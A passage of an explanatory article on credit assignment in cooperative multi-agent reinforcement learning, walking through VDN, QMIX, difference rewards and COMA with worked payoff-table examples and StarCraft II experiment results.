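# Implicit and explicit credit assignment in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

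## What is the credit-assignment problem in a team with one shared reward?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error to pursue a common goal. Each program, called an agent, observes something, acts, and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward, which is a numerical score for how things went. Every agent receives the same reward. For example, a city might put a separate agent at each traffic signal and reward them all based on traffic flow across the whole network. Researchers have used this approach to train armies in the video game StarCraft II, with one agent per unit, and more recently to train teams of language models. *s3* (Jha, Faria et al., 2026) let four copies of a model send one another messages and gave all four a single score for the team's answer.

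The credit-assignment problem is to work out how much each agent's action contributed to a reward that the whole team received. *LangMARL* (2026), which extends multi-agent learning to natural language, defines the problem more practically as building a separate learning signal for each agent from the shared reward. Such a signal may train an agent well without accurately measuring the agent's contribution, so a method can solve the problem in the second sense but not the first.

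### The setting

Most researchers model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it roughly as follows. At each time step, all the agents act at once, and their combined choices form the joint action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the joint action (the "Markov" property). The team receives one reward, and each agent receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state. Since no agent sees what the others see, each has to act on its own history of observations and actions. A policy maps such a history to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and a joint policy is one policy per agent. The aim is the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. Finding it exactly takes essentially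 doubly exponential computation in the worst case, even when every rule of the world is known, whereas a single agent that sees the full state needs only polynomial computation.

A team problem with two agents, one state and one step is enough to show where credit assignment goes wrong. Each agent chooses A or B without seeing the other's choice, and the team receives the reward in the table. The payoffs come from a longer game in *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018).

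| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1 | 8 |

Suppose agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B, and both receive a reward of 1. Agent 1 chose badly, because switching to B would have raised the reward to 8, while agent 2 chose well, because switching to A would have lowered it to 0. Neither agent can tell from the shared reward whether its own choice was good. Seeing the other's action would not be enough either, because the answer depends on the rewards for joint actions they did not play.

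### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The return is the total reward from the present step to the end, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. An action value, Q, is the expected return from taking a given action in a given situation and following the policy from then on. A state value, V, is the expected return in that situation before the agent has picked an action. The advantage of an action, Q − V, is how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average. The game above lasts one step, so its return is just the reward. If both agents choose between A and B by coin toss, agent 1's action value is 0.5 for A (the average of 0 and 1) and 4.5 for B (the average of 1 and 8). The state value is 2.5, so the advantages are −2 and +2.

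Q-learning keeps an estimate of every action value. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Single returns vary a lot, so these methods usually subtract a baseline that does not depend on the chosen action, which reduces the noise without changing the average direction of learning. Actor-critic methods learn a value estimate, the critic, and use it to evaluate the policy, the actor. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's latest experience, while off-policy methods such as Q-learning can also reuse old experience stored in a replay buffer.

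An agent also has to try actions that it does not currently favour. Agents commonly use epsilon-greedy exploration, acting at random with a small probability epsilon and otherwise taking the action that looks best. Agents in a team often share parameters as well, meaning that they all use one neural network trained on their pooled experience. They can still behave differently if the network receives each agent's index as an input.

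### Why the shared reward is noisy, and noisier in large teams

Suppose both agents learn by policy gradient and again play (A,B), for a reward of 1. Without a baseline, the positive reward makes both actions more likely, including agent 1's choice of A, which was a mistake. With the coin-tossing average of 2.5 as the baseline, the reward counts as −1.5 and makes both actions less likely, including agent 2's choice of B, which was right. Any single number shared by both agents, positive or negative, pushes one of them the wrong way.

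Over many plays these errors cancel. Against a coin-tossing partner, the average signal after subtracting the baseline is −2 for A and +2 for B, which are exactly the advantages. Amato reports an older, more general result that the policy gradient for the whole team splits into one gradient per agent, each using the shared reward. So, at least for this kind of learning, the shared reward points each agent in the right direction on average, but it takes many plays for that average to show.

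Much of the noise comes from teammates who are exploring. If agent 1 repeatedly plays B while agent 2 picks its action by coin toss, agent 1 receives 8s and 1s at random, and all of that variation comes from agent 2. The average reward also changes. If agent 2 plays B with probability p, then B is worth 1 + 7p to agent 1, so its value rises from 1 to 8 as agent 2 learns to play B, even though the game stays the same. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

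As a team grows, each agent has less influence on the shared reward relative to its teammates. *All learning is local*, by Chang, Ho and Kaelbling, compares this to replacing a personal coach with a large class that is told only how it did as a group. If the reward is a sum of n independent contributions of similar spread, one agent's action accounts for about 1/n of the variation in the reward. In one of the paper's tests, ten agents moved around a grid without interfering with each other, and each received the sum of all their rewards. About half of the ordinary Q-learners found the best route. When the rest caught up, the team reward rose for reasons the early learners could not observe, and the early learners lost their good behaviour.

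*On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng) gives a lower bound on the number of trials a team needs to learn from a shared reward. In its worst case, each of n agents has two actions, one of them right, and the team reward is the fraction of agents that chose correctly. That reward can take only n + 1 values in one trial, so a record of m trials can come out in at most (n + 1)^m ways. From this record the learner has to get close to the right one of 2^n combinations of actions, so m must grow almost in proportion to n. For 100,000 traffic lights, the paper suggests roughly 100,000 days of experience, but its formula, with the constants and logarithm included, shows only that at least about 2,800 are needed. An agent that saw its own part of the reward would need a single day.

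*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives a more severe example, in which N agents each choose between two actions with equal probability and the team is rewarded only when all agree. The chance that a policy gradient estimated from one play points in the right direction shrinks in proportion to 0.5^N. This result holds if only one of the two unanimous choices is rewarded. The paper rewards both, which makes the true gradient zero at equal probabilities, so there is no right direction. With ten agents, roughly one play in a thousand gives the agents anything to learn from.

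*COSAC* (2026) compared methods for estimating each agent's advantage in teams whose members act in turn and whose rewards add up. The error of methods that assign one advantage to the whole team grew with team size, while the error of a method that estimates each agent's credit separately stayed nearly constant. For a team of two, though, one of the shared-advantage methods was more accurate.

One solution is to reward each agent separately. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) uses this approach because shared rewards are hard to scale to many agents. But someone has to design the separate rewards, and they can easily encourage the wrong behaviour. Jha and colleagues found that rewarding each language-model agent for its own success created a social dilemma and undermined cooperation. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) note in *Value-Decomposition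 Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* that even for a single agent, only a small class of hand-designed rewards is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

### Two simple approaches

The simplest approach is to ignore the problem. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and the team reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Claus and Boutilier (1998) called such agents independent learners in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. They should do well enough in the two-agent game above, since B is better than A whatever the partner does (1 + 7p against p). They run into trouble when an action is good only if teammates take particular actions.

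Claus and Boutilier illustrate this problem with a game in which two agents each have three actions. Two matching pairs of actions earn 10, a safe middle pair earns 2, and mixing up the two good actions brings a penalty, for example 100. All other combinations earn 0. Against a partner that still acts at random, each of the good actions averages −30 and the safe one averages 0.67. Both agents therefore learn to play safe, and each one's choice reinforces the other's. Independent learning also loses the guarantee that Q-learning will converge to correct values, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Rashid and colleagues still call independent Q-learning a surprisingly strong benchmark, although it never learned to win consistently on their six StarCraft II maps.

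The opposite approach is to treat the team as a single agent that sees everything and picks the joint action. This removes the credit-assignment problem, because the learner needs only a value for each joint action and doesn't have to divide the reward among agents. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With two actions each, two agents have four joint actions, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. The trained controller also needs every agent's observations before any agent can act, so it doesn't work for robots that can't communicate.

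Claus and Boutilier tested agents that each learn the values of joint actions but control just their own action. These agents did only slightly better than independent learners, because each one chooses by averaging the joint values over how it expects its partner to behave, and that average is roughly what an independent learner estimates.

The central learner can fail even with just two agents, so size is not its only weakness. Sunehag and colleagues saw this in small grid worlds where the pair had to fetch objects or pass each other in corridors, and they named it the "lazy agent" problem. One agent learns a useful policy, and the other's exploration then interferes with it and lowers the team reward. Training therefore discourages the second agent from learning, and only the first does useful work. Their example is a two-player football team rewarded for goals. The weaker player's shots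 lead to worse outcomes on average, so that player learns to stop shooting.

The problem also occurs outside central learners. Sunehag and colleagues saw it in their own method, VDN, on a fetching task with a single corridor, when the two agents had separate networks. Sharing parameters fixed it there, because two agents with one network cannot easily split into a worker and an idler. On another task, sharing parameters hurt performance because one agent's rewards were ten times the size of the other's.

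### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Most current methods fall between ignoring teammates and merging them into one agent. Under centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), training may use the full state and all agents' actions, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations. This suits simulators, where the computer already holds the complete state and can log every action, and where no radio link limits what agents can share. Lowe and colleagues also point out that once a learner knows every agent's action, the environment no longer shifts as policies change. In the two-agent game, for example, (A,B) gives a reward of 1 and (B,B) a reward of 8, however often agent 2 plays B. After training, the engineers discard the central parts and keep the individual policies.

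A team that must keep learning in the field, with no simulator and no shared communication channel, cannot use centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE). Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined CTDE formally, and includes under the term any centralised help during learning, such as parameter sharing.

CTDE makes it possible to estimate the team's value well, but each agent still needs its own learning signal from that estimate. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides existing methods into implicit and explicit ones. Implicit methods, such as VDN and QMIX, combine one quantity per agent into the team value, so training the team value also divides the credit among the agents. Explicit methods, such as COMA, learn the team value, then use a specified formula to compute each agent's share of it.

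## How do value-decomposition methods divide a shared reward?

Value-decomposition methods give each agent a score for every available action. During training, they combine the scores of the chosen actions into one estimate of the team's value and adjust the scores until that estimate matches the rewards the team receives. They never compare a single agent's score with a reward, so researchers call the scores utilities. Amato points out that a utility need not estimate any expected return. It can be any number that helps make the combined estimate accurate. Below, Q_i is agent i's utility and Q_tot is the combined estimate.

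### The condition that lets agents act alone

After training, each agent takes the action with its own highest utility, and nobody computes Q_tot any more. This works only if those separate choices together form the best joint action according to Q_tot. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition Individual-Global-Max, or IGM. Write h_i for agent i's history of observations and actions, a_i for its action, and argmax for the action that gives the highest value. The utilities satisfy IGM for Q_tot at a given set of histories if

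argmax Q_tot(h_1, …, h_n, a_1, …, a_n) = (argmax Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(h_n, a_n))

The left side searches over all joint actions, while on the right side each agent searches only its own actions. The condition concerns only the best actions, so the utilities can rank the others in any order and have any scale. It can hold even when Q_tot is inaccurate, in which case the agents choose the joint action that maximizes the inaccurate estimate.

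IGM also reduces the computation needed for training. Each Q-learning update needs the value of the best next action, which for a team is the best joint action. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the QMIX paper, includes a StarCraft II battle of 27 marines against 30. Each marine has up to 36 actions: four moves, one attack per enemy, stopping and doing nothing. The team therefore has up to about 10^42 joint actions, but with IGM the learner finds the best one by looking up at most 972 utilities.

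### VDN adds the utilities

Value-decomposition networks, or VDN, use the simplest possible combination:

Q_tot = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

A sum is largest when every term is largest, so VDN satisfies IGM automatically. Sunehag and colleagues motivate the sum with a team whose reward is a sum of parts, each depending on one agent's observation and action. The expected return then splits into one part per agent. Each part can still depend on what the teammates do, but VDN approximates it from the agent's own history.

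For each stored step the learner computes a target, y, which is the reward plus the discounted sum of every agent's highest utility at the next step. The error is δ = y − Q_tot, and training reduces its square. By the chain rule, gradient descent changes agent i's network in proportion to

δ × (∂Q_tot/∂Q_i) × (the gradient of Q_i with respect to the network's parameters)

The derivative in the middle sets agent i's share of the team error δ. It measures how fast Q_tot rises with agent i's utility. The last factor only spreads the resulting change over the agent's own parameters. In VDN the middle derivative is always 1, so every agent receives the full error, whether or not its action contributed to it.

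The two-agent game from the previous section shows how credit arises anyway. The team earns 0 if both agents play A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both play B. Suppose that all utilities start at zero and that each update changes the chosen actions' utilities by a tenth of the error. The agents first play (A,B) and earn 1. The error is 1, so agent 1's utility for A and agent 2's utility for B both rise to 0.1, and agent 1's mistake gets the same credit as agent 2's good choice. Next they play (B,B) and earn 8. The estimate was 0.1, so the error is 7.9, and the utilities for B rise to 0.79 for agent 1 and 0.89 for agent 2. Agent 1 now prefers B because its two actions were followed by different rewards, although neither update separated the two agents' contributions.

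If the agents keep choosing by coin toss, VDN's estimates settle around the sum that fits the payoffs with the least squared error:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | −1.5 (true reward 0) | 2.5 (true reward 1) |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 2.5 (true reward 1) | 6.5 (true reward 8) |

No sum of the agents' utilities can fit this reward better. Moving from A to B adds 1 to the reward if the partner plays A and 7 if the partner plays B, but a sum has to add the same amount in both cases. VDN settles on the average, 4. This leaves errors of +1.5 for the matching pairs and −1.5 for the mixed ones. The errors average to zero for each utility, but every single play still produces an error, so the utilities keep fluctuating even though the game is deterministic.

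*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) solves this fitting problem for any number of agents n. An agent's utility for an action is the average target over the data in which it took that action, minus (n − 1)/n times the overall average target, plus a constant. In the example, with the constants set to zero, both agents have a utility of 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75 for A and 4.5 − 1.25 = 3.25 for B. The constants can take any values that sum to zero across the team. For instance, adding 100 to both of agent 1's utilities and subtracting 100 from both of agent 2's changes neither Q_tot nor either agent's behaviour. We therefore can't use the level of a utility to judge which agent contributes more. The data does determine the gap between the utilities of one agent's actions, which here is 4, the same as the gap between the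 advantages of −2 and +2 in the previous section.

Wang and colleagues call this implicit counterfactual credit assignment, because each action is compared with an average over the alternatives. They derive the formula by assuming that the agents choose independently while collecting data, try every action, and can each work out the state from their own observations. The formula also averages over the learner's stored data. If agent 2 played B with probability p in the stored games, agent 1's credit for choosing B over A is 1 + 6p, which ranges from 1 to 7. The credit therefore measures how useful B was alongside the teammates in the replay buffer, who may play quite differently from the current ones.

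### QMIX bends the sum

Rashid and colleagues observed that IGM holds if raising any agent's utility never lowers Q_tot, that is, if ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent. They call this condition monotonicity, and it is less restrictive than requiring Q_tot to be a sum of the agents' utilities.

The journal version of the QMIX paper proves that monotonicity implies IGM by changing one agent's action at a time. If agent 1 switches from its action in any joint action to its highest-utility action, its utility rises or stays the same, so Q_tot does not fall. The same holds as each of the other agents switches in turn, so Q_tot ends at least as high as it started. Since the starting point was arbitrary, no joint action can beat the combination of highest-utility actions, although another may tie with it where Q_tot is flat. IGM can also hold without monotonicity, and QMIX cannot fit some payoffs that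 later methods such as QTRAN, Weighted QMIX and QPLEX try to handle.

QMIX builds monotonicity into the wiring. Each agent has a network that takes its current observation and its previous action, summarises the history in a recurrent layer (a layer with memory), and outputs one utility per action. A second network, the mixing network, takes the utilities of the chosen actions and outputs Q_tot. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) writes the mixing network as one formula:

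Q_tot = ELU(q W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2

Here q is the row of chosen utilities, W_1 and W_2 are tables of weights, and b_1 and b_2 are constants called biases. ELU is an increasing function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones to values between −1 and 0. All the weights are zero or positive, while the biases can have any sign. Because the weights are non-negative and ELU is increasing, raising a utility can't lower the output. The more common ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero, would be a bad choice here. Negative utilities would tend to stay negative after multiplication by non-negative weights, so ReLU would turn them into zero and no gradient would reach the agents.

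Small networks called hypernetworks take the full state of the environment as input and produce the mixing network's weights and biases. An absolute value keeps the weights from going negative. The hypernetworks let the weights depend on the state in any way. If the state were instead fed straight into the mixing network alongside the utilities, Q_tot could never fall as a state feature, such as the enemy's health, increased. Using the state gives QMIX information during training that VDN does not use. Execution stays decentralised because the agents need neither the mixing network nor the hypernetworks to act. Amato adds that this use of the state is theoretically sound, since the state supplements the agents' histories and the agents never choose their actions from it.

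A mixing network with a single hidden unit can fit the example game exactly. It does so when each agent's utility is 0 for A and 1 for B, both input weights are ln 7 (about 1.95), the hidden bias is −2 ln 7 (about −3.89), the output weight is 49/6 (about 8.17) and the output bias is 8.

| Joint action | Input to ELU | Output of ELU | Q_tot | ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i, either agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | −3.89 | −0.98 | 0 | 0.32 |
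| (A,B) or (B,A) | −1.95 | −0.86 | 1 | 2.27 |
| (B,B) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15.9 |

The derivative in the last column was 1 everywhere in VDN. Here, an error at (B,B) moves each agent's utility 49 times as strongly as an equal error at (A,A), because the curve is steeper at (B,B). If the two agents had different input weights, the same error would also move one agent's utility more than the other's. The weights come from the state, so these proportions can change from one moment to the next.

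The derivatives of QMIX's joint value with respect to the agents' utilities are all zero or positive, so a single error pushes every chosen utility in the same direction or leaves some unchanged. When the agents play (A,B), QMIX cannot raise agent 2's utility for B and lower agent 1's utility for A in the same update, though it can move one further than the other. Separating a good choice from a bad one therefore still takes many plays, as it does in VDN.

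The steepening curve can also let overestimates build up. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* proves that in QMIX the derivative of the joint value with respect to an agent's utility never falls as that utility rises. A utility that is already too high therefore receives at least as large a share of the next error as it would if it were lower. The paper adds a penalty to the training loss to hold the derivative down.

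### One training update, and a game that VDN loses

The example game is the second half of a two-step game that Rashid and colleagues designed to show how VDN and QMIX differ. At the first step, only agent 1's action matters. If it plays A, the team moves to a state in which every joint action earns 7. If it plays B, the team moves to the example game, with payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8. The first step earns no reward, and the discount factor is 0.99. The best plan is for agent 1 to play B and then for both agents to play B, which earns a reward of 8.

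Suppose QMIX has already learned the second step correctly, and the learner draws a stored first step in which agent 1 played B and agent 2 played A. The update goes as follows.

1. The agent networks compute their utilities, and the learner picks out those of the actions taken, B for agent 1 and A for agent 2.
2. The hypernetworks turn the first state into weights and biases, and the mixing network combines the two utilities. Say the result is Q_tot = 5.
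3. Older copies of all these networks, called target networks, evaluate the next state. Each agent's highest utility there is for B, and mixing the two gives 8. Thanks to IGM, this is the maximum over all four joint actions.
4. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, so the error is 2.92.
5. Gradient descent sends the error back through the mixing network, changing the hypernetworks and the agent networks together. If the derivative is 1.5 for agent 1 and 0.2 for agent 2, agent 1's network receives 4.38 and agent 2's receives 0.58.

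In practice the learner does this for a batch of whole episodes, and it copies the current networks into the target networks about every hundred episodes. VDN's update has the same form, but a plain sum replaces the mixing network, so both derivatives equal 1.

Rashid and colleagues trained both methods on this game for 5,000 episodes. The agents acted at random throughout, so that they would encounter every state and action and only the form of Q_tot could limit what a method learned. The table compares the learned values of Q_tot with the true ones.

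| State | Values | (A,A) | (A,B) | (B,A) | (B,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | True | 6.93 | 6.93 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| | VDN | 6.94 | 6.94 | 6.35 | 6.36 |
| | QMIX | 6.93 | 6.93 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| After agent 1 plays A | True | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| | VDN | 6.99 | 7.02 | 6.99 | 7.02 |
| | QMIX | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| After agent 1 plays B | True | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| | VDN | −1.87 | 2.31 | 2.33 | 6.51 |
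| | QMIX | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

VDN's values in the last state are close to −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, the best additive fit. They are still highest for the best joint action, so VDN would play that state perfectly if it got there. But VDN values the state at about 6.5 instead of 8 and uses that estimate in its first-step targets, so it prefers the guaranteed 7. QMIX learns to get the 8. Its first-step values also correctly stay the same whatever agent 2 does, since agent 2's first action has no effect.

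Independent Q-learners also settled for a reward of 7. Agent 1 valued B at 4.47 in the first step, close to the 4.5 that B earns on average with a random partner. Rashid and colleagues also tested reduced versions of QMIX. A version whose mixing weights do not depend on the state still reached 8, since every agent sees the full state in this game. A version that uses the state but combines the agents' values only as a weighted sum got 7, because a weighted sum can't fit these payoffs.

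This result depends on the random play. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, if both agents play B with probability p in the last state, the best additive estimate for (B,B) is 2 + 12p − 6p². The estimate is 6.5 at p = 0.5 and exceeds 7 from about p = 0.6. Since B already has the higher utility in that state, a VDN team that gradually stopped exploring would play it more often there, and could come to value the state correctly as long as it kept visiting it. Wang and colleagues prove a related result, that additive methods become more stable near the best policy when the data comes from the agents' current behaviour. They also show that these methods can diverge with old or random data.

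One hand-picked game is weak evidence about the general case, so Rashid and colleagues also tested randomly generated one-step games in the journal version. Each game had two to four agents with two to four actions each, a best payoff of 10, and other payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 10. The agents in these games also explored completely at random. Over ten runs per setting, QMIX's estimate of the best payoff was much closer to 10 than VDN's.

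### The early experiments

The experiments that established these methods date from 2017 to 2020 and are no longer current. Amato describes VDN as now mainly a baseline, and names QPLEX as one of the best current methods of centralised training for decentralised execution. The early experiments are still worth knowing because they tested the methods' components separately.

Sunehag and colleagues tested nine architectures on seven two-player tasks, running each combination ten times for 50,000 episodes. Each agent saw only a 5×5 window of the map. In Fetch, the object-carrying task, the team earned 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. The other tasks were Checkers and versions of Switch, the corridor-passing task. Every architecture that summed individual utilities did much better than the independent learners and the fully centralised ones. A centralised agent also improved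 when it added a value for each player's action instead of using a separate value for each joint action.

Some of VDN's success depended on additions to the basic method. Sharing one network between the agents solved the lazy-agent problem on the one-corridor version of Fetch. On Switch, also giving the network each agent's index, so that the two agents could take different roles, worked better than sharing alone. Letting the agents exchange information inside their networks made learning harder overall but helped on Checkers, which was designed to require such communication.

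Sunehag and colleagues also plotted the two agents' utilities during a game of Fetch. Each agent's utility rose shortly before that agent picked something up or dropped it off, and fell afterwards, although the environment gave every reward to the whole team. The plot suggests that VDN learned to assign individual credit from the shared reward, but it covers only a single game. In Fetch, the team reward is also a sum of rewards for separate events, each caused by one player, as VDN assumes. All seven tasks had two players, and Sunehag and colleagues left larger teams to future work.

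In 2018, Rashid and colleagues compared independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX on six small StarCraft II battles between equal armies, with 20 training runs per method. Every 100 episodes, they paused training and measured the team's win rate over 20 test games without exploration. VDN beat independent Q-learning on every map, and QMIX always did at least as well as VDN. QMIX's lead over VDN was largest on the two biggest maps with mixed unit types. On those maps, a fixed rule that sends every unit after the nearest enemy won 45% and 70% of its games, more than VDN did. QMIX learned to put its close-range Zealots in front of its Stalkers, which shoot from a distance and are vulnerable to enemy Zealots. VDN's units ran left and then fought whatever came into range.

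QMIX differs from VDN in two ways: it uses the state, and it can bend the sum. To find out which one matters, Rashid and colleagues trained three versions in between:

- QMIX-NS has a nonlinear mixing network whose weights do not depend on the state.
- QMIX-Lin forms a weighted sum of the utilities, with weights chosen by the state.
- VDN-S is VDN plus one extra term that depends on the state.

With three identical marines on each side, nonlinear mixing was unnecessary. On two maps with mixed units, only full QMIX did well, and QMIX-NS performed barely better than VDN. Rashid and colleagues concluded in 2018 that a team with mixed units needs both the state and nonlinear mixing.

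Rashid and colleagues changed that conclusion in the journal version, which used the 14 harder battle maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), with five runs per method. By final median win rate, QMIX was ahead of VDN on eight maps, level on four and behind on two, and three of its eight leads were three percentage points or less. Rashid and colleagues repeated the ablations on three maps where the gap was wide. VDN won 84% of games and QMIX 97% with eight mixed units a side, 21% and 58% with two Colossi against 64 Zerglings, and 1% and 69% with ten mixed units against twelve.

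VDN-S again performed between VDN and QMIX, so the state explains part of the gap between them. QMIX-Lin matched QMIX on the easiest of the three maps and did worse on the other two. When Rashid and colleagues plotted the mixing functions that QMIX had learned, they were almost linear, even though QMIX-Lin's worse results had seemed to be further evidence that the nonlinearity helps. In the Colossi battle, the functions curved noticeably only in the last few of 53 time steps.

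To explain this, they built QMIX-2Lin, which has two layers of weights like QMIX but no ELU between them. Two linear layers can only compute a weighted sum, so QMIX-2Lin can represent the same functions as QMIX-Lin. But it performed about as well as full QMIX, falling slightly behind only in the Colossi battle. In a separate test on made-up data, with four agents and fixed targets, QMIX-2Lin also reduced its error as fast as QMIX and faster than QMIX-Lin. So most of the benefit of the second layer came from easier training. Replacing ELU with a more strongly curved function made the learned mixing more curved but hardly changed the win rates.

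Another experiment tested whether QMIX outperformed VDN simply because it has more parameters during training. VDN improved with larger agent networks, especially on the map with ten units against twelve, but still did not match QMIX with smaller agent networks.

When QMIX's mixing is a weighted sum, as on these maps, ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i is agent i's weight, so each agent receives the team's error multiplied by a non-negative number that depends on the state but not on the agents' utilities. The ability to fit payoffs like 0, 1, 1 and 8, which determines success in the two-step game, contributed little to the wins in StarCraft. The evidence comes from three maps that Rashid and colleagues picked because QMIX had a large lead there, so it explains that lead well but is a weaker guide to tasks where teammates' actions depend on each other more tightly.

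## How does a counterfactual critic measure one agent's contribution?

In VDN and QMIX, one play pushes every agent's utility in the same direction, so it takes many plays to distinguish a good choice from a bad one. Explicit methods try to do this within a single play by comparing what the team achieved with what it would have achieved if one agent had acted differently and its teammates had not. This comparison is older than the best-known explicit method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which uses a learned critic to estimate the outcome that did not happen.

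### Difference rewards and the aristocrat utility

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer looked for a private reward that would make each member of a large team useful to the whole. An agent that raises its own reward should also raise the team's, and it should be able to notice how its actions affect its reward. Giving every agent the team reward meets the first requirement, but in a large team it fails the second.

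Their solution is to subtract from the team reward something that the agent cannot influence. The simplest version is the difference reward:

D_i = r(s, a) − r(s, (c_i, a_−i))

Here r is the team reward, s the state, a the joint action, a_−i the actions of agent i's teammates, and c_i a default action chosen for agent i. The second term does not depend on agent i's actual action, so if the agent switches to an action that raises D_i by 3, the team reward also rises by 3. The subtraction also removes much of the teammates' effect on the reward, and all of it if the team reward is a sum of independent contributions.

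The default can be a "null" action, which amounts to removing the agent from the team. Wolpert and Tumer call the result the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film. They also define the aristocrat utility, named for comparing an agent's action with its average one. It subtracts from the team reward its average over all the actions the agent might have chosen, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each. Under mild approximations, it gives the agent the clearest signal of any reward built by this kind of subtraction.

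The two-agent game shows how the choice of default action affects an agent's measured contribution. The team earns 0 if both agents play A, 1 if their actions differ and 8 if both play B. Suppose they play (A,B) and earn 1.

| What the formula subtracts | Agent 1, who played A | Agent 2, who played B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shared reward) | 1 | 1 |
| The reward if the agent had played A | 0 | 1 |
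| The reward if the agent had played B | −7 | 0 |
| The average over a coin toss between A and B | −3.5 | +0.5 |

In every row, agent 1 would have received 7 more credit by playing B, so each version ranks agent 1's actions correctly. Changing the default shifts the credit for all of an agent's actions by the same amount. Agent 1's mistake gets zero credit when the default is A, as does agent 2's good choice when the default is B. Using the average instead gives agent 1 negative credit and agent 2 positive credit.

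Wolpert and Tumer had earlier tested the wonderful life utility on a problem in which each player picks a night to visit a bar, and everyone enjoys it less if too few or too many people come. They report that total enjoyment was orders of magnitude higher than with the shared reward.

Difference rewards are hard to use without a simulator that can return to any state, because they need the reward for an action that nobody took. Such a simulator can replay the step with the default action, once for each agent. This is difficult in StarCraft and impossible in the real world. Training a network to predict the missing rewards avoids the replays but adds prediction errors, and someone still has to choose the default action.

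The guarantee also covers only a single step. Over a longer task, the subtracted term depends on the state, which the agent's earlier actions helped to produce. An agent could therefore raise its total difference reward by steering the team into states where its default action would do badly.

The aristocrat utility needs no default, but its reward changes as the agent learns, because the average it subtracts depends on the agent's own policy. For example, when agent 2 plays B, agent 1 earns 3.5 for playing B if it picks its actions by coin toss. If agent 1 always plays B, it earns 0 for the same action, because the average is then equal to the reward for B. Wolpert and Tumer found it easier in practice to go back to a fixed default close to the agent's average action.

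### COMA's critic and its credit formula

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the simulator with a critic. Each agent has an actor, a recurrent network that turns its own history into probabilities over its actions. A single centralised critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return the team should expect if it takes joint action a in state s and then follows its current policies. Only training uses the critic. Agent i's credit is

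A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′ | h_i) Q(s, (a′, a_−i))

The sum runs over every action a′ available to agent i, and π_i(a′ | h_i) is the probability that the agent picks a′ given its history h_i. This sum is the counterfactual baseline, the team's expected return if agent i resampled its action while its teammates' actions stayed fixed. The formula has the same form as the aristocrat utility, but it uses the expected return instead of the immediate reward, so the credit includes the action's effect on later rewards.

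Suppose the critic has learned the example game exactly, both agents choose by coin toss, and they play (A,B), which has a value of 1. Agent 1's baseline holds agent 2's action at B and averages the values of agent 1's two options, giving ½ × 1 + ½ × 8 = 4.5, so agent 1's credit is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. Agent 2's baseline holds agent 1's action at A and averages 0 and 1, so agent 2's credit is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. The table gives the credits for all four joint actions, next to the advantage that both agents would share if the learner subtracted the state value of 2.5 instead.

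| Joint action | Team reward | Shared advantage | COMA, agent 1 | COMA, agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (A,B) | 1 | −1.5 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| (B,A) | 1 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| (B,B) | 8 | +5.5 | +3.5 | +3.5 |

COMA gives every A a negative credit and every B a positive one, which a shared number cannot do when the agents differ.

The baseline needs a value for each action the agent did not take, and COMA's critic computes all of these, along with the value of the action taken, in one pass through the network. It takes the state, the teammates' actions, and the observation of the agent under evaluation as inputs, and outputs one value for each of that agent's own actions. The learner can process all the agents in a single batch. With five agents and eleven actions each, the critic has eleven outputs, while a critic with one output per joint action would need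 161,051 and be far too large. The input grows only linearly with the number of agents.

Training repeats the following cycle.

1. The agents play a few episodes with their current policies. A batch holds 30 records, one per agent per episode, so a team of five plays six episodes.
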